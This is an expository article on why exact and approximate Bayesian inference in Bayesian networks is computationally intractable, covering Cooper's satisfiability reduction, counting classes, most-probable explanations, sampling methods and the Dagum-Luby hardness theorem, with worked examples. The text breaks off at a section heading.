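# Computational intractability of Bayesian inference and the accuracy any agent can reach

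## What must an agent compute to hold the right belief?

Bayesian inference is a method for revising beliefs in light of evidence. An agent (a person, a firm or a computer program) starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis it takes seriously. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, then determines the posterior, which is the probability the agent should give each hypothesis after seeing the evidence. Physicists, biologists and epidemiologists use the method routinely, and many philosophers treat it as the standard of rational belief. The rule is short, but its implications for a large model can be hard to compute. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that computing posteriors exactly is, in general, as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast method, and in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved the same for approximating them. Whether these theorems limit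 the accuracy of every possible agent is less settled.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, starts from a small medical example. One person in a thousand has a certain disease, and a test comes up positive ten times as often for people who have it as for people who don't: say 90% of the time against 9%. Out of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive. The other 99,900 are healthy, and 8,991 of them test positive anyway. A patient with a positive result therefore has 90 chances in 9,081 of being ill, just under 1%. With h for the hypothesis and e for the evidence, the rule is

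P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

The denominator, P(e), is the probability of seeing the evidence whether or not h is true. Here it has two terms, 0.9 × 0.001 for the ill and 0.09 × 0.999 for the healthy, because the world has only two relevant states. The difficulty starts with P(e), because it needs a term for every state of the world that the agent has not ruled out.

### The sum behind a posterior

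A real patient might have any of several hundred diseases, and more than one at once. To reason about all of them together an agent needs a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values the variables can take. For n yes-or-no variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so nobody could write the distribution out as a list. A Bayesian network is a compact way of specifying it. Each variable is a node in a graph, arrows run into it from the variables that directly influence it (its parents), and each node carries a table of its probabilities for every setting of its parents. The arrows never form a loop. As Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, sets out, the joint distribution is then the product of the entries:

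P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A Bayesian network of 100 binary variables, each with at most three parents, needs at most 800 probabilities, while listing the full joint distribution would take about 10³⁰.

But the saving is in the description. Suppose the agent has observed some findings e and wants the probability of one disease, d₁. It must add up the joint probability over every setting of the diseases it has neither observed nor asked about:

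P(d₁ | e) = [ Σ P(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, e) ] / P(e), with the sum running over all settings of d₂, …, dₙ

Each setting is a possible explanation of the evidence, and each adds to the total. A cough has four possible explanations: flu, pneumonia, both or neither. The agent cannot assess the diseases separately, even if they occur independently in the population, because in a patient with a cough, evidence for flu makes pneumonia less likely.

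With 50 binary causes, the sum for P(e) has 2⁵⁰ terms, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, and a computer that adds a billion terms per second finishes in roughly 13 days. With 100 causes, the same computer takes about 4 × 10¹³ years, or about 3,000 times the age of the universe. A million such computers working in parallel would finish the 50-cause sum in about a second but would still need about 40 million years for 100 causes.

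Doctors and computer scientists have built networks much bigger than that. Jaakkola and Jordan (2011), in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, studied one with about 600 diseases in an upper layer and about 4,000 findings (symptoms, test results) in a lower one, which gives some 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of diseases. (The work dates from the late 1990s, which matters for the running times.) Negative findings take very little computation, because they don't require adding up these combinations one by one. In this network a finding is absent only if every disease the patient has fails to produce it, so the probability of an absent finding is a product with one factor per disease. A sum over such products splits into many small sums. For example, the expression (a₁ + b₁)(a₂ + b₂)…(a₁₀₀ + b₁₀₀) has 2¹⁰⁰ terms when multiplied out, but 100 additions and 99 multiplications give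 its value.

The splitting fails for positive findings. The probability of a finding that is present is one minus such a product, and multiplying out m of these gives 2ᵐ products. The best exact method that Jaakkola and Jordan had, David Heckerman's Quickscore algorithm, could handle roughly 20 positive findings. Their test cases, a standard set drawn from clinical conferences, had a median of 36 positive findings and a maximum of 61, and they estimated that Quickscore would need an average of 50 years to solve them. Since each extra positive finding doubles the work, a machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more, which is still too few for the median case.

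How hard it is to compute a sum with astronomically many terms depends on whether a shortcut exists. There is one for negative findings. Heckerman found a partial shortcut for positive findings, and someone else might find a better one. Proving that no better shortcut exists takes a different kind of argument.

### What makes a problem hard

Computational complexity theory is the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem, especially time, grow with the input size n. For a Bayesian network, n is the total size of its tables. Theorists mainly distinguish polynomial growth (such as n, n² or n³) from exponential growth (such as 2ⁿ). Doubling n quadruples a running time of n², while adding just one to n doubles a running time of 2ⁿ. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares the difference between polynomial and exponential growth to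 that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length.

A problem is tractable, in the usual sense, if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. Aaronson concedes that an exponential algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be faster than a polynomial one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps on any input of practical interest. Researchers keep the convention partly because such cases are rare in practice and partly because it is robust. A polynomial-time program that calls another polynomial-time program still runs in polynomial time, and whether a problem is tractable doesn't depend on which ordinary computer design is used.

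P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names is quick, but finding the list seems to require trying an enormous number of groups, and nobody knows a significantly faster way. If P equals NP, then whatever is easy to check is also easy to find. Whether they are equal was still an open question when Fortnow wrote in December 2026, though nearly all complexity theorists work on the assumption that the two classes differ.

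Without a proof of that, theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction quickly translates any instance of problem X into an instance of problem Y with the same answer. A fast method for Y therefore gives a fast method for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. The standard starting point is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some setting of the variables. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* covers in detail. Reducing satisfiability to a new problem is therefore enough to show that the new problem is NP-hard.

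A problem can be NP-hard without requiring exponential time, though people often treat the two as the same. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that decides satisfiability, for formulas with a fixed number of variables per clause, in time that grows more slowly than any true exponential but faster than any polynomial. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains the result and adds that the algorithm can also count the solutions within the same time. The algorithm has no practical effect for now. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in any computer's memory.

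Counting problems have their own class, #P (pronounced "sharp P"). An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists, and its #P counterpart is to count the solutions. A Bayesian agent's task is closer to counting, because a posterior is a ratio of two weighted counts over states of the world. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since the count shows whether a solution exists, and theorists believe it is much harder. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) compares two sums that differ only in the signs of their terms. The determinant of an n × n matrix has one term for each ordering of n objects, half of them with a minus sign, and schoolbook elimination computes it in polynomial time. The permanent is the same sum without the minus signs. Leslie Valiant proved that computing the permanent is as hard as any problem in #P, and nobody knows whether any #P-hard problem has a polynomial-time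 algorithm.

An agent might also use a randomized algorithm, since many practical methods of inference rely on random sampling. RP is the class of problems with a fast randomized algorithm that never answers "yes" wrongly and answers "yes" at least half the time when that is correct. BPP allows errors in both directions, provided their probability is small. Repeating the algorithm reduces that probability further, and Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) uses a version in which the chance of error on an input of length n is below 2⁻ⁿ. According to Huggins, complexity theorists believe that P and RP are the same class, in which case randomness gives no fundamental advantage.

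All of these definitions refer to the worst case. The running time of an algorithm at size n is its time on the slowest input of that size, so a problem can count as hard because of a few unusual inputs. Average-case analysis instead measures how an algorithm performs on inputs drawn from a fixed probability distribution. A problem that is hard in the worst case can be tractable on typical inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists satisfiability among the NP-hard problems that algorithms solve in polynomial time on average, or on a large share of the instances that come up in practice. The artint.info textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* makes the same point about inference in Bayesian networks, which often have structure that an algorithm can exploit.

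### Three sources of error

An agent can be badly wrong about a patient without having run out of computing time, and it is worth separating the causes. Let p be the posterior that a correct model would give on the evidence available, m the posterior that the agent's own model implies, and r the probability the agent actually reports. Penalize the agent by the squared distance between r and the outcome, counting illness as 1 and health as 0. Its expected penalty is then

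p(1 − p) + (r − p)², where r − p = (m − p) + (r − m)

The part p(1 − p) comes from having too little evidence. After a single positive test, p is about 0.01, and some patients with that result are ill while most are not. An agent can't tell them apart by thinking longer, but it might with another test.

The difference m − p comes from a wrong model. Neyman's patient then takes five tests, which may be correlated in ways the patient doesn't know about, and all five come up positive. If the tests are independent, each multiplies the odds by ten, and the probability of disease rises to 99%. If they all depend on the same reagent and always agree, four of them add no information and the probability is still about 1%. In that case, an agent that assumes independence will arrive at 99% instead of about 1%, even though its arithmetic is correct.

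The remaining difference, r − m, is the computational gap. The agent's model and evidence together determine m, but the agent cannot work it out. A doctor with a perfect copy of the 600-disease network and a full list of findings is in this position. Philosophers often exclude this gap by assuming that a rational agent knows every consequence of what it knows, an idealization called logical omniscience. Aaronson opens with a remark by Alan Turing, who thought it a fallacy to assume that the consequences of a fact come to mind along with the fact.

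If the model is right, so that m = p, the gap adds exactly (r − m)² to the penalty. If the model is wrong, the gap can raise or lower the penalty, because a calculation error can happen to offset a model error, and an agent that computes better may only follow a bad model more closely. In practice, different sources of error also occur together. Neyman describes weather forecasters as working from coarse observations (about 1,000 automated surface stations and fewer than 200 radar towers in the United States), made with instruments that may be out of calibration, and running their simulations on some of the fastest computers in the world. Neyman reports that such forecasts did worse than historical averages beyond ten days. Better data would help, but Neyman judges that even perfect, very fine-grained data would leave the forecasters severely short of computing power.

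### The claim

The claim to test is that the computational gap prevents any agent, however it is built, from keeping r close to m when it must answer in a feasible time. The claim needs a stated margin for "close", since an error in the tenth decimal place would not matter. It also needs a stated range of inputs, where an input is a network together with some evidence, and its strength depends heavily on the range chosen.

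- All inputs. For every fast algorithm there is some input on which its answer misses by more than the margin. Worst-case hardness theorems can deliver this, on the assumption that P and NP differ (or, for agents that toss coins, that randomized algorithms cannot solve everything in NP quickly either). It is compatible with an agent that never meets a bad input in its life.
- Typical inputs. There is a distribution of inputs, one that somebody can actually write down and draw from, on which every fast algorithm misses by more than the margin a noticeable fraction of the time. A worst-case theorem does not by itself supply such a distribution. Cryptographers need problems of this kind, and much of the encryption on the internet has relied on the belief that factoring large numbers is one.
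- The inputs an agent meets. Here the distribution is whatever the world and the agent's own choice of models produce. Nobody can write it down, so mathematics alone cannot settle the matter, and the evidence has to come partly from experience with real problems.

Experience so far is mixed. In the diagnostic network, exact methods were far too slow for the difficult cases drawn from clinical conferences. But Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points to tools that solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems (those that are both NP-hard and in NP). Fortnow now teaches NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, though textbooks once treated it as a reason to give up.

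Whichever range of inputs one has in mind, hardness is a property of infinite families of questions. Any single question, even one about 100 diseases, can be answered by a fast program that just prints the correct number, and an agent that happened to have a table of correct answers could look up any question in it. If there is a limit, it applies to agents that have to answer questions nobody has worked out for them in advance.

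## Why is the exact posterior intractable to compute?

Heckerman's shortcut became impractical at about 20 positive findings, but that doesn't rule out a better shortcut. Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, translated satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a logical formula's variables makes it true, into inference. The translation turns the formula into a Bayesian network with one output node, which has a non-zero probability of being true exactly when such a setting exists. A fast program for exact inference in every Bayesian network would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

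### From a formula to a network

The reduction works on formulas made of clauses. A clause joins three variables, any of which may be negated, with "or". A setting of all the variables, called an assignment, satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. Deciding whether a formula of this kind has a satisfying assignment is already NP-hard. Tacettin (2002), in *A Polynomial Transformation from Vertex Cover Problem to Exact Inference Problem*, sets out Cooper's construction in detail:

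1. Each variable of the formula becomes a node with no parents that is true with probability 1/2. These nodes are independent fair coins, so each of the 2ⁿ assignments has the same prior probability, 1/2ⁿ.
2. Each clause becomes a node whose parents are the three variables in it. Its table has eight rows, one per setting of the parents. The clause node is true with probability 1 in the seven rows that satisfy the clause and with probability 0 in the remaining row.
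3. An output node, Y, has to be true exactly when all the clause nodes are. Making every clause node a parent of Y would give Y a table with 2ᵐ rows for m clauses, and merely writing it down would take exponential time. A chain of AND nodes avoids this. The first has two clause nodes as parents, the next has the first AND node and the third clause node, and so on until the last one, which is Y. Each table in the chain has four rows.

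For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, the network needs 100 probabilities for the coins, 3,200 for the clauses and 1,596 for the chain, or 4,896 in all. Without the chain, the table for Y alone would have about 10¹²⁰ rows.

The coins are the only source of chance in this network. Once they have landed, the tables fix the value of every other node, and Y is true if and only if the coins have landed on a satisfying assignment. So

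P(Y = true) = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2ⁿ

which is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution.

The formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) illustrates the mechanism. It has two variables per clause to keep the table short. Because it has only two clauses, the chain consists of a single AND node, Y.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ or x₂ | not x₁ or x₃ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | **true** |
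| true | true | false | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | true | true | **true** |
| true | false | false | true | false | false |
| false | true | true | true | true | **true** |
| false | true | false | true | true | **true** |
| false | false | true | false | true | false |
| false | false | false | false | true | false |

Four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so P(Y = true) = 1/2. Now suppose an agent observes that Y is true and wants the posterior of x₂. Among the four assignments with x₂ true, three satisfy the formula, so Bayes' rule gives

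P(x₂ = true | Y = true) = (3/4 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 3/4

The table confirms this, since x₂ is true in three of the four remaining rows. The coins x₁ and x₃ were independent before the evidence, but if Y and x₁ are both true, x₃ must be true as well. An agent can read all this off a table when there are three variables, but with 100 it would need either a table of 2¹⁰⁰ rows or a method that doesn't list every row.

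### Counting solutions

Cooper's proof that exact inference is NP-hard only requires deciding whether P(Y = true) is above zero. An exact algorithm computes the value of P(Y = true), and multiplying that value by 2ⁿ gives the number of satisfying assignments. Exact inference is therefore also #P-hard.

An agent that computes only posteriors doesn't avoid the difficulty of computing P(Y = true), the denominator in Bayes' rule, because the posteriors contain the same information. In the example, the agent first sets x₂ to its more likely value, true, which has posterior probability 3/4. With that added to the evidence, x₃ is true with probability 2/3. With both added, x₁ is true with probability 1/2. The product, 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4, is the posterior probability of this complete assignment. Since the satisfying assignments are equally likely, there must be four of them. For any satisfiable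 formula with n variables, the same procedure uses n posteriors to find both a solution and the total number of solutions. If the formula has no solution, the procedure produces an assignment that fails the clauses, which is easy to check.

Complexity theorists often prefer yes-or-no problems, and the yes-or-no version of inference is to decide whether a probability exceeds a given threshold. This problem belongs to the class PP (probabilistic polynomial time). A problem is in PP if some fast coin-tossing program accepts on more than half of its possible sequences of tosses when the answer is "yes", and on half or fewer when the answer is "no". Kwisthout (2011), in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, describes the threshold version of inference as PP-complete, meaning it is in PP and at least as hard as every other problem in PP. Answers to threshold questions are also nearly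 as informative as the exact number. In Cooper's network, P(Y = true) must be a multiple of 1/2ⁿ, so an agent could find it by repeated halving with n + 1 threshold questions.

PP resembles BPP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve with a small chance of error, but in PP the majority can be extremely thin. Kwisthout shows this by taking any formula, adding a new variable z, and asking whether most assignments satisfy "the formula, or z". Exactly half of the assignments make z true, and all of those satisfy it. A majority therefore exists if and only if the original formula has at least one solution, so PP contains all of NP. If the original formula has 50 variables and a single solution, a random assignment satisfies the new formula with probability 1/2 + 1/2⁵¹. An agent would need on the order of 10³⁰ samples to detect an excess that small by majority vote, far more than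 the roughly 10¹⁵ steps it takes to try every assignment.

In 2021, Akmal and Williams proved in *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* that, for any fixed clause length, an algorithm can decide in linear time whether at least half of the assignments satisfy a formula. For several decades, researchers had assumed that this majority question stays hard when every clause has at most three variables, because satisfiability does. It is easier partly because a three-variable clause rules out one assignment in eight, and clauses with no variables in common do so independently, so six such clauses leave fewer than half of the assignments. Most long formulas contain many more than six such clauses, so the answer is immediately no, and the exceptions have enough structure for an algorithm to exploit. Akmal and Williams cite a number of earlier papers on inference and planning that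 had treated this problem as hard, and add that Williams had made the same mistake.

After this correction, exact inference in general is still PP-complete, because a network can encode formulas with clauses of any length. Even for short clauses, Akmal and Williams made only the leading part of the count easy to compute, and the remaining digits are as hard as before. Their algorithm also doesn't help an agent that has to condition on a formula. The full version of *MAJORITY-3SAT* considers whether the probability of one formula given another reaches a threshold. If the evidence only fixes the values of some variables, this is easy to decide for a formula with at most three variables per clause. If the evidence is itself an arbitrary formula of this kind, the question is NP-hard even when it concerns a single variable. The proof builds a solution one variable at a time, much as in the example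 above. Such evidence may have a tiny prior probability, and the posterior depends on what fraction of the few assignments that satisfy the evidence also satisfy the formula in question.

### Where deduction is easy and belief is hard

Every clause in the worked example's formula has two variables, and an algorithm can decide in linear time whether such a formula has a solution. Leslie Valiant proved that counting the solutions is nevertheless #P-complete. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, found other simple classes of formula for which deciding satisfiability is easy but counting solutions is hard.

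One of them consists of Horn formulas, in which each clause has at most one variable without a negation. Such a clause amounts to a rule, like "if the patient has a fever and a rash, order a blood test", and programmers have long used sets of these rules to represent expert knowledge because drawing conclusions from them takes only linear time. Another class is that of monotone formulas, which contain no negations at all. Satisfying a monotone formula takes no thought, since setting every variable to true always works. Roth proved that counting the solutions is intractable for both classes, even with very short clauses and with each variable appearing only a few times. (Roth also showed that approximating the count is intractable for most of these classes.)

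An agent might be able to tell instantly what follows from its rules and what is consistent with them, yet have no feasible way to compute how strongly it should believe a statement the rules leave open. That degree of belief depends on every case the rules permit, while a deduction requires finding only one chain of rules or one counterexample.

Inference also remains hard in strongly restricted networks. *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages* (2016) shows that it is PP-complete even for networks made only of coins and AND nodes, without negation. It becomes easy if the agent only asks about nodes being true. A true AND node forces all its parents to be true, and their parents in turn, so the probability is a product of coin probabilities, with nothing to sum. A false AND node doesn't determine which of its parents are false. The 600-disease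 network has the reverse asymmetry, since absent findings are the easy ones. The difficulty of inference within a single network can therefore depend on what the agent observes.

### Looking for the best explanation instead

A doctor might settle for the single best account of a patient's symptoms instead of the probability of each disease. This account is called the most probable explanation, the assignment to all the unobserved variables that has the highest posterior probability. The joint probability of a complete assignment is a product with one factor per node, so computing it requires no sum. But the agent has to search through exponentially many assignments, and Shimony proved in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) that this search is NP-hard. According to Kwisthout, it remains NP-hard even when every variable is binary and no node has more than two parents or two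 children.

An agent that guessed the most probable explanation would have trouble confirming it. The agent could quickly compare it with any given alternative, but nobody knows a generally fast way to confirm that no alternative is more probable. Kwisthout lists that problem as co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Computing the explanation's posterior probability also requires solving the counting problem, because P(e) is in the denominator.

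Even with unlimited computing time, the most probable explanation can give an individual variable its less probable value. If one coin in the worked example is biased so that x₂ is true with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, the most probable explanation given that Y is true becomes x₁ true, x₂ false, x₃ true, with posterior probability 1/3. The other three solutions each have probability 2/9, and x₂ is true in all of them, so x₂ is true with probability 2/3.

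A diagnostician usually wants something between a full explanation and a single probability. *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2004) describes an engineer diagnosing a faulty machine. The engineer wants the most likely combination of working and broken components, not the signals passing between them, most of which are unmeasured. Computing the most probable explanation and then ignoring the signals usually gives the wrong combination, for the reason x₂ illustrates. Picking the most likely state of each component separately can also fail, because the states may not fit together. The engineer has to find the most probable assignment to some of the variables while summing over the rest.

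Park and Darwiche proved that the yes-or-no version of this task is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains both NP and PP and that theorists believe is larger than either. In an NP problem, a proposed solution is easy to check. Here, scoring one proposed combination of broken components means adding up the probabilities of all the signals that could go with it, which is a PP problem, and there are exponentially many combinations to score. If the engineer wants to explain every unobserved variable, no sum is needed and the task becomes an NP problem. If there are no variables to explain, only the sum remains, so the task is a PP problem.

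Finding the best partial explanation also stays hard in some networks where the other two tasks become easy. These include networks in which at most one path connects any two nodes, and networks with no evidence whose probabilities are all close to 1/2. The tables in Cooper's reduction contain only 0, 1/2 and 1, and Huggins traces the hardness of computing a single posterior to tables of this kind. The second case shows that finding the best partial explanation can be hard without them.

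### How far the theorem reaches

Cooper concluded that an efficient exact algorithm for all Bayesian networks is unlikely to exist, and that instead of looking for one, researchers should develop algorithms for special kinds of network, algorithms that are fast on average, and approximations. The conclusion depends on P and NP being different.

The theorem concerns the worst case for an algorithm that must accept any network and any evidence. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks*, a later paper on exact methods, states these conditions and adds that some algorithms take less than exponential time on certain classes of network. (One of the most important classes is defined by treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree.) The paper also describes the worst-case time as exponential, which is a stronger claim than NP-hardness can establish.

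Cooper's theorem therefore does not show how hard exact inference is in any particular network, including the 600-disease network. The evidence that exact inference was infeasible there came from Quickscore's running time on real cases. A doctor's network may look nothing like the reduction's chain of clauses, and it may have structure the reduction lacks that an exact algorithm could use.

Inference can be hard even if the model is fixed and the agent can study it before any evidence arrives, because the difficulty can come entirely from the evidence. With 100 variables there are 1,293,600 possible three-variable clauses. Suppose one network has 100 coins and a node for every one of those clauses, but no AND chain. An agent faces a particular formula when it observes that the formula's clause nodes are true and observes no other nodes. The probability of that evidence is again the number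 of satisfying assignments divided by 2¹⁰⁰. One network for each number of variables is therefore enough to encode every formula made of three-variable clauses, and the agent learns which formula it faces only when the evidence arrives.

A more serious reservation is that Cooper's proof concerns exact computation, which requires distinguishing probabilities that are almost equal. For a formula with 100 variables, P(Y = true) is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ if there is a single solution and zero if there is none. An algorithm that cannot tell these apart counts as a failure in the proof, though hardly any decision would depend on the difference.

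## Does settling for an approximation help?

Reporting a probability of 0.546781 does little harm when the right figure is 0.546780, but reporting 0.96 when it is 0.01 can do a lot, to use the examples in *Probabilistic Inference and Accuracy Guarantees*. Asking only for a rough answer gets around Cooper's theorem very well when there is no evidence to take into account. Dagum and Luby proved that with evidence, no fast algorithm can guarantee a better answer on every input than always reporting 50%, unless P equals NP.

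There are two common ways to measure the error. An absolute approximation v of a probability p lies within a fixed distance ε of p (p − ε ≤ v ≤ p + ε). A relative approximation lies within a fixed factor 1 + ε of p (p/(1 + ε) ≤ v ≤ p(1 + ε)). Suppose the chance of a reactor failure is one in a million. An estimate of 4% has an absolute error below 0.05, whereas an estimate within a factor of two must lie between one in two million and two in a million. Because p is at most 1, any relative approximation is also an absolute one with the same ε, so relative approximations are at least as hard to find.

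| | Absolute error of at most 0.05 | Within a factor of 2 | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without evidence | fast, by sampling | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Probability given evidence | NP-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |

### Estimating a probability without evidence

An agent can estimate the probability that a node is true by simulating the network with Max Henrion's method, forward sampling. The agent draws a value for each node that has no parents, then for their children using the table rows that match the values drawn for their parents, and so on down the graph. One pass takes about as many steps as there are nodes. The agent repeats this and reports the fraction of passes in which the node was true.

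By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the agent's estimate from N samples misses by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, the agent needs N = ln 40 / (2 × 0.05²), or about 738 samples. The formula doesn't depend on the network's size, so 738 samples are enough for ten nodes or ten million, but reducing the error to 0.005 takes about 74,000.

In Cooper's network, where the output node Y is true when random coin flips satisfy a formula, 738 samples give P(Y = true) to within 0.05. That accuracy is not enough to determine whether the formula has a solution. If only one of 2¹⁰⁰ assignments satisfies it, the agent will almost certainly report zero, which is well within the margin.

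A relative approximation would settle the question, because the only number within a fixed factor of zero is zero. Relative approximation is therefore NP-hard even without evidence. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, describe how this difficulty shows up in sampling. To estimate p within a factor of 1 + ε, with a probability δ of failure, an agent needs about

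N = 4 ln(2/δ) / (p ε²)

samples. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 1.5 million samples if p is one in a thousand and 1.5 trillion if p is one in a billion. The agent can't even work out N beforehand, since N depends on the unknown p. Just deciding whether N is finite means deciding whether p is above zero, which is NP-hard.

### Conditioning on rare evidence

Evidence makes little difference to the difficulty of exact computation, because the threshold version is PP-complete with or without it. *Probabilistic Parameterized Polynomial Time* (2018) notes that approximation is harder with evidence than without it. Rejection sampling, an adaptation of forward sampling, shows why. The agent simulates the network as before, discards every sample that disagrees with the evidence, and computes its fractions from the rest. If the evidence has a prior probability of 1/1,000, the agent needs about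 738,000 draws to keep 738. If the probability is 2⁻⁵⁰, it needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ draws, which would take 26 years at a billion draws per second.

A detailed set of evidence nearly always has a low probability. Suppose a doctor records 50 independent findings, each present in half of all patients. Every possible record has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, so rejection sampling is impractical for every patient because it would need about 2⁵⁰ samples on average to produce one that matches the record.

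Other sampling methods have similar problems. Likelihood weighting fixes the evidence nodes at their observed values and weights each sample by the probability of the evidence in that sample. It discards no samples, but if only a few states of the world make the evidence likely, those states carry nearly all the weight and the agent rarely draws them. Dagum and Chavez report that both methods can take exponential time when the observations are rare. Estimating the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule separately doesn't help if the estimates are accurate only to within a small absolute error. When both numbers are near 10⁻¹⁵, an error of 0.05 in each leaves their ratio undetermined.

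A Markov chain lets the agent sample without waiting for the evidence to occur by chance. The agent starts in a state that agrees with the evidence and changes one variable at a time, with probabilities chosen so that the fraction of time it spends in each state approaches that state's posterior probability. This can take very long, and sometimes it never happens. For example, suppose a formula's clauses force all n variables to have the same value. The formula has two solutions, all true and all false, so the posterior probability of x₁ given that the formula is true is 1/2. A chain that starts at "all true" can never leave, because changing any single variable violates a clause. The agent therefore estimates the probability of x₁ as 1, however long the chain runs.

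Other methods can handle that formula easily, and plenty of rare evidence is easy to handle too. Suppose an agent tosses a coin 1,000 times to find out whether its probability of heads is 0.5 or 0.6. Any sequence it sees had a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, yet the agent can compute the posterior by counting heads and doing a few multiplications. The failure of some samplers therefore doesn't rule out a cleverer method that works on all networks.

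### Why no cleverer method works everywhere

Dagum and Luby answered that question in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* (1993). Their theorem has a deterministic and a randomized part, and Huggins states both:

- Unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can approximate P(h | e) for every network and all evidence, either with a fixed absolute error below 1/2 or within a fixed factor.
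- Unless NP is contained in RP, no randomized polynomial-time algorithm can do so with high probability.

A small addition to Cooper's network is enough to prove the deterministic part. Take a formula with n variables and build the network as before, ending in the node Y. Then add 2n more fair coins and a chain of AND nodes whose last node, R, is true exactly when all the new coins land heads. R is true with probability 2⁻²ⁿ, which does not depend on the formula. Finally, add a node E, the OR of Y and R. The agent observes that E is true and wants the posterior probability of Y.

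If the formula has no solution, Y cannot be true, so the rare event R must have happened and the posterior of Y is exactly 0. If the formula has k solutions, let q = k/2ⁿ be the probability of Y. Then

P(Y = true | E = true) = q / (q + (1 − q) × 2⁻²ⁿ)

With ten variables and a single solution, q is about 0.00098, while R has a probability of about 0.00000095. Both explanations of the evidence are unlikely, but Y is about a thousand times more likely than R, so its posterior is 0.99903. More solutions raise it further. The exact posterior is therefore 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and above 0.999 if it is satisfiable. An algorithm with an absolute error of at most 0.49 must return at most 0.49 in the first case and more than 0.5 in the second, so the agent can tell from the output whether a solution exists. If the error limit is even closer to 1/2, adding a few coins makes R rarer and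 widens the gap.

The event R keeps the evidence possible even when the formula is unsatisfiable, so the posterior is always defined. Kwisthout writes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the original proof also decides satisfiability for clauses of three variables, with one evidence node and at most three parents per node. The network here meets the same limits.

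An agent that always reports 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, even without looking at the evidence, so 1/2 is the loosest error margin that could matter. In the worst case, a computational gap is therefore unavoidable even if "close" only means beating that constant answer.

The earlier procedure for finding a solution one variable at a time, given that Y is true, also works with crude estimates, as long as each error is below 1/2. This is why the randomized part of the theorem refers to RP. If the estimate for a variable is at least 1/2, the true posterior is above 0, so some solution makes the variable true. If the estimate is below 1/2, the true posterior is below 1, so some solution makes it false. The agent sets the variable accordingly and moves to the next one.

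In the earlier worked example, (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), the posterior of x₂ is 3/4. An estimator with an error of up to 0.49 might report 0.3. The agent would then set x₂ to false, which is the less probable value but still leaves one solution. The posteriors of x₁ and x₃ are now both 1, so their estimates must exceed 1/2, and the agent sets both to true, which solves the formula.

Suppose the estimator is randomized and occasionally misses its error limit. The agent can run it several times for each variable and take the median, which makes it likely that all n estimates are good enough. It then answers "yes" only if the resulting assignment makes every clause of the formula true. The agent can miss a solution through bad luck, but it never reports one that doesn't exist, as RP requires.

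The theorem also covers posterior sampling, in which the agent draws random states of the world from the posterior instead of computing a probability. With 738 draws, it could estimate any posterior probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. A fast posterior sampler for all networks would therefore imply that NP is contained in RP.

The networks in these proofs contain tables with entries of 0 and 1. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, Dagum and Luby (1997) restated their result with the condition that the network may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. This condition matters for which models allow fast inference. If all variables are discrete and at most one path connects any two nodes, exact inference takes linear time. But if such a network also contains continuous variables that depend linearly on their parents, with Gaussian noise, *Inference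 in Hybrid Networks* (2013) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an absolute error below 1/2 unless P = NP. The proof encodes the problem of deciding whether any subset of a given set of whole numbers adds up to a target.

### What a solver for NP problems would buy

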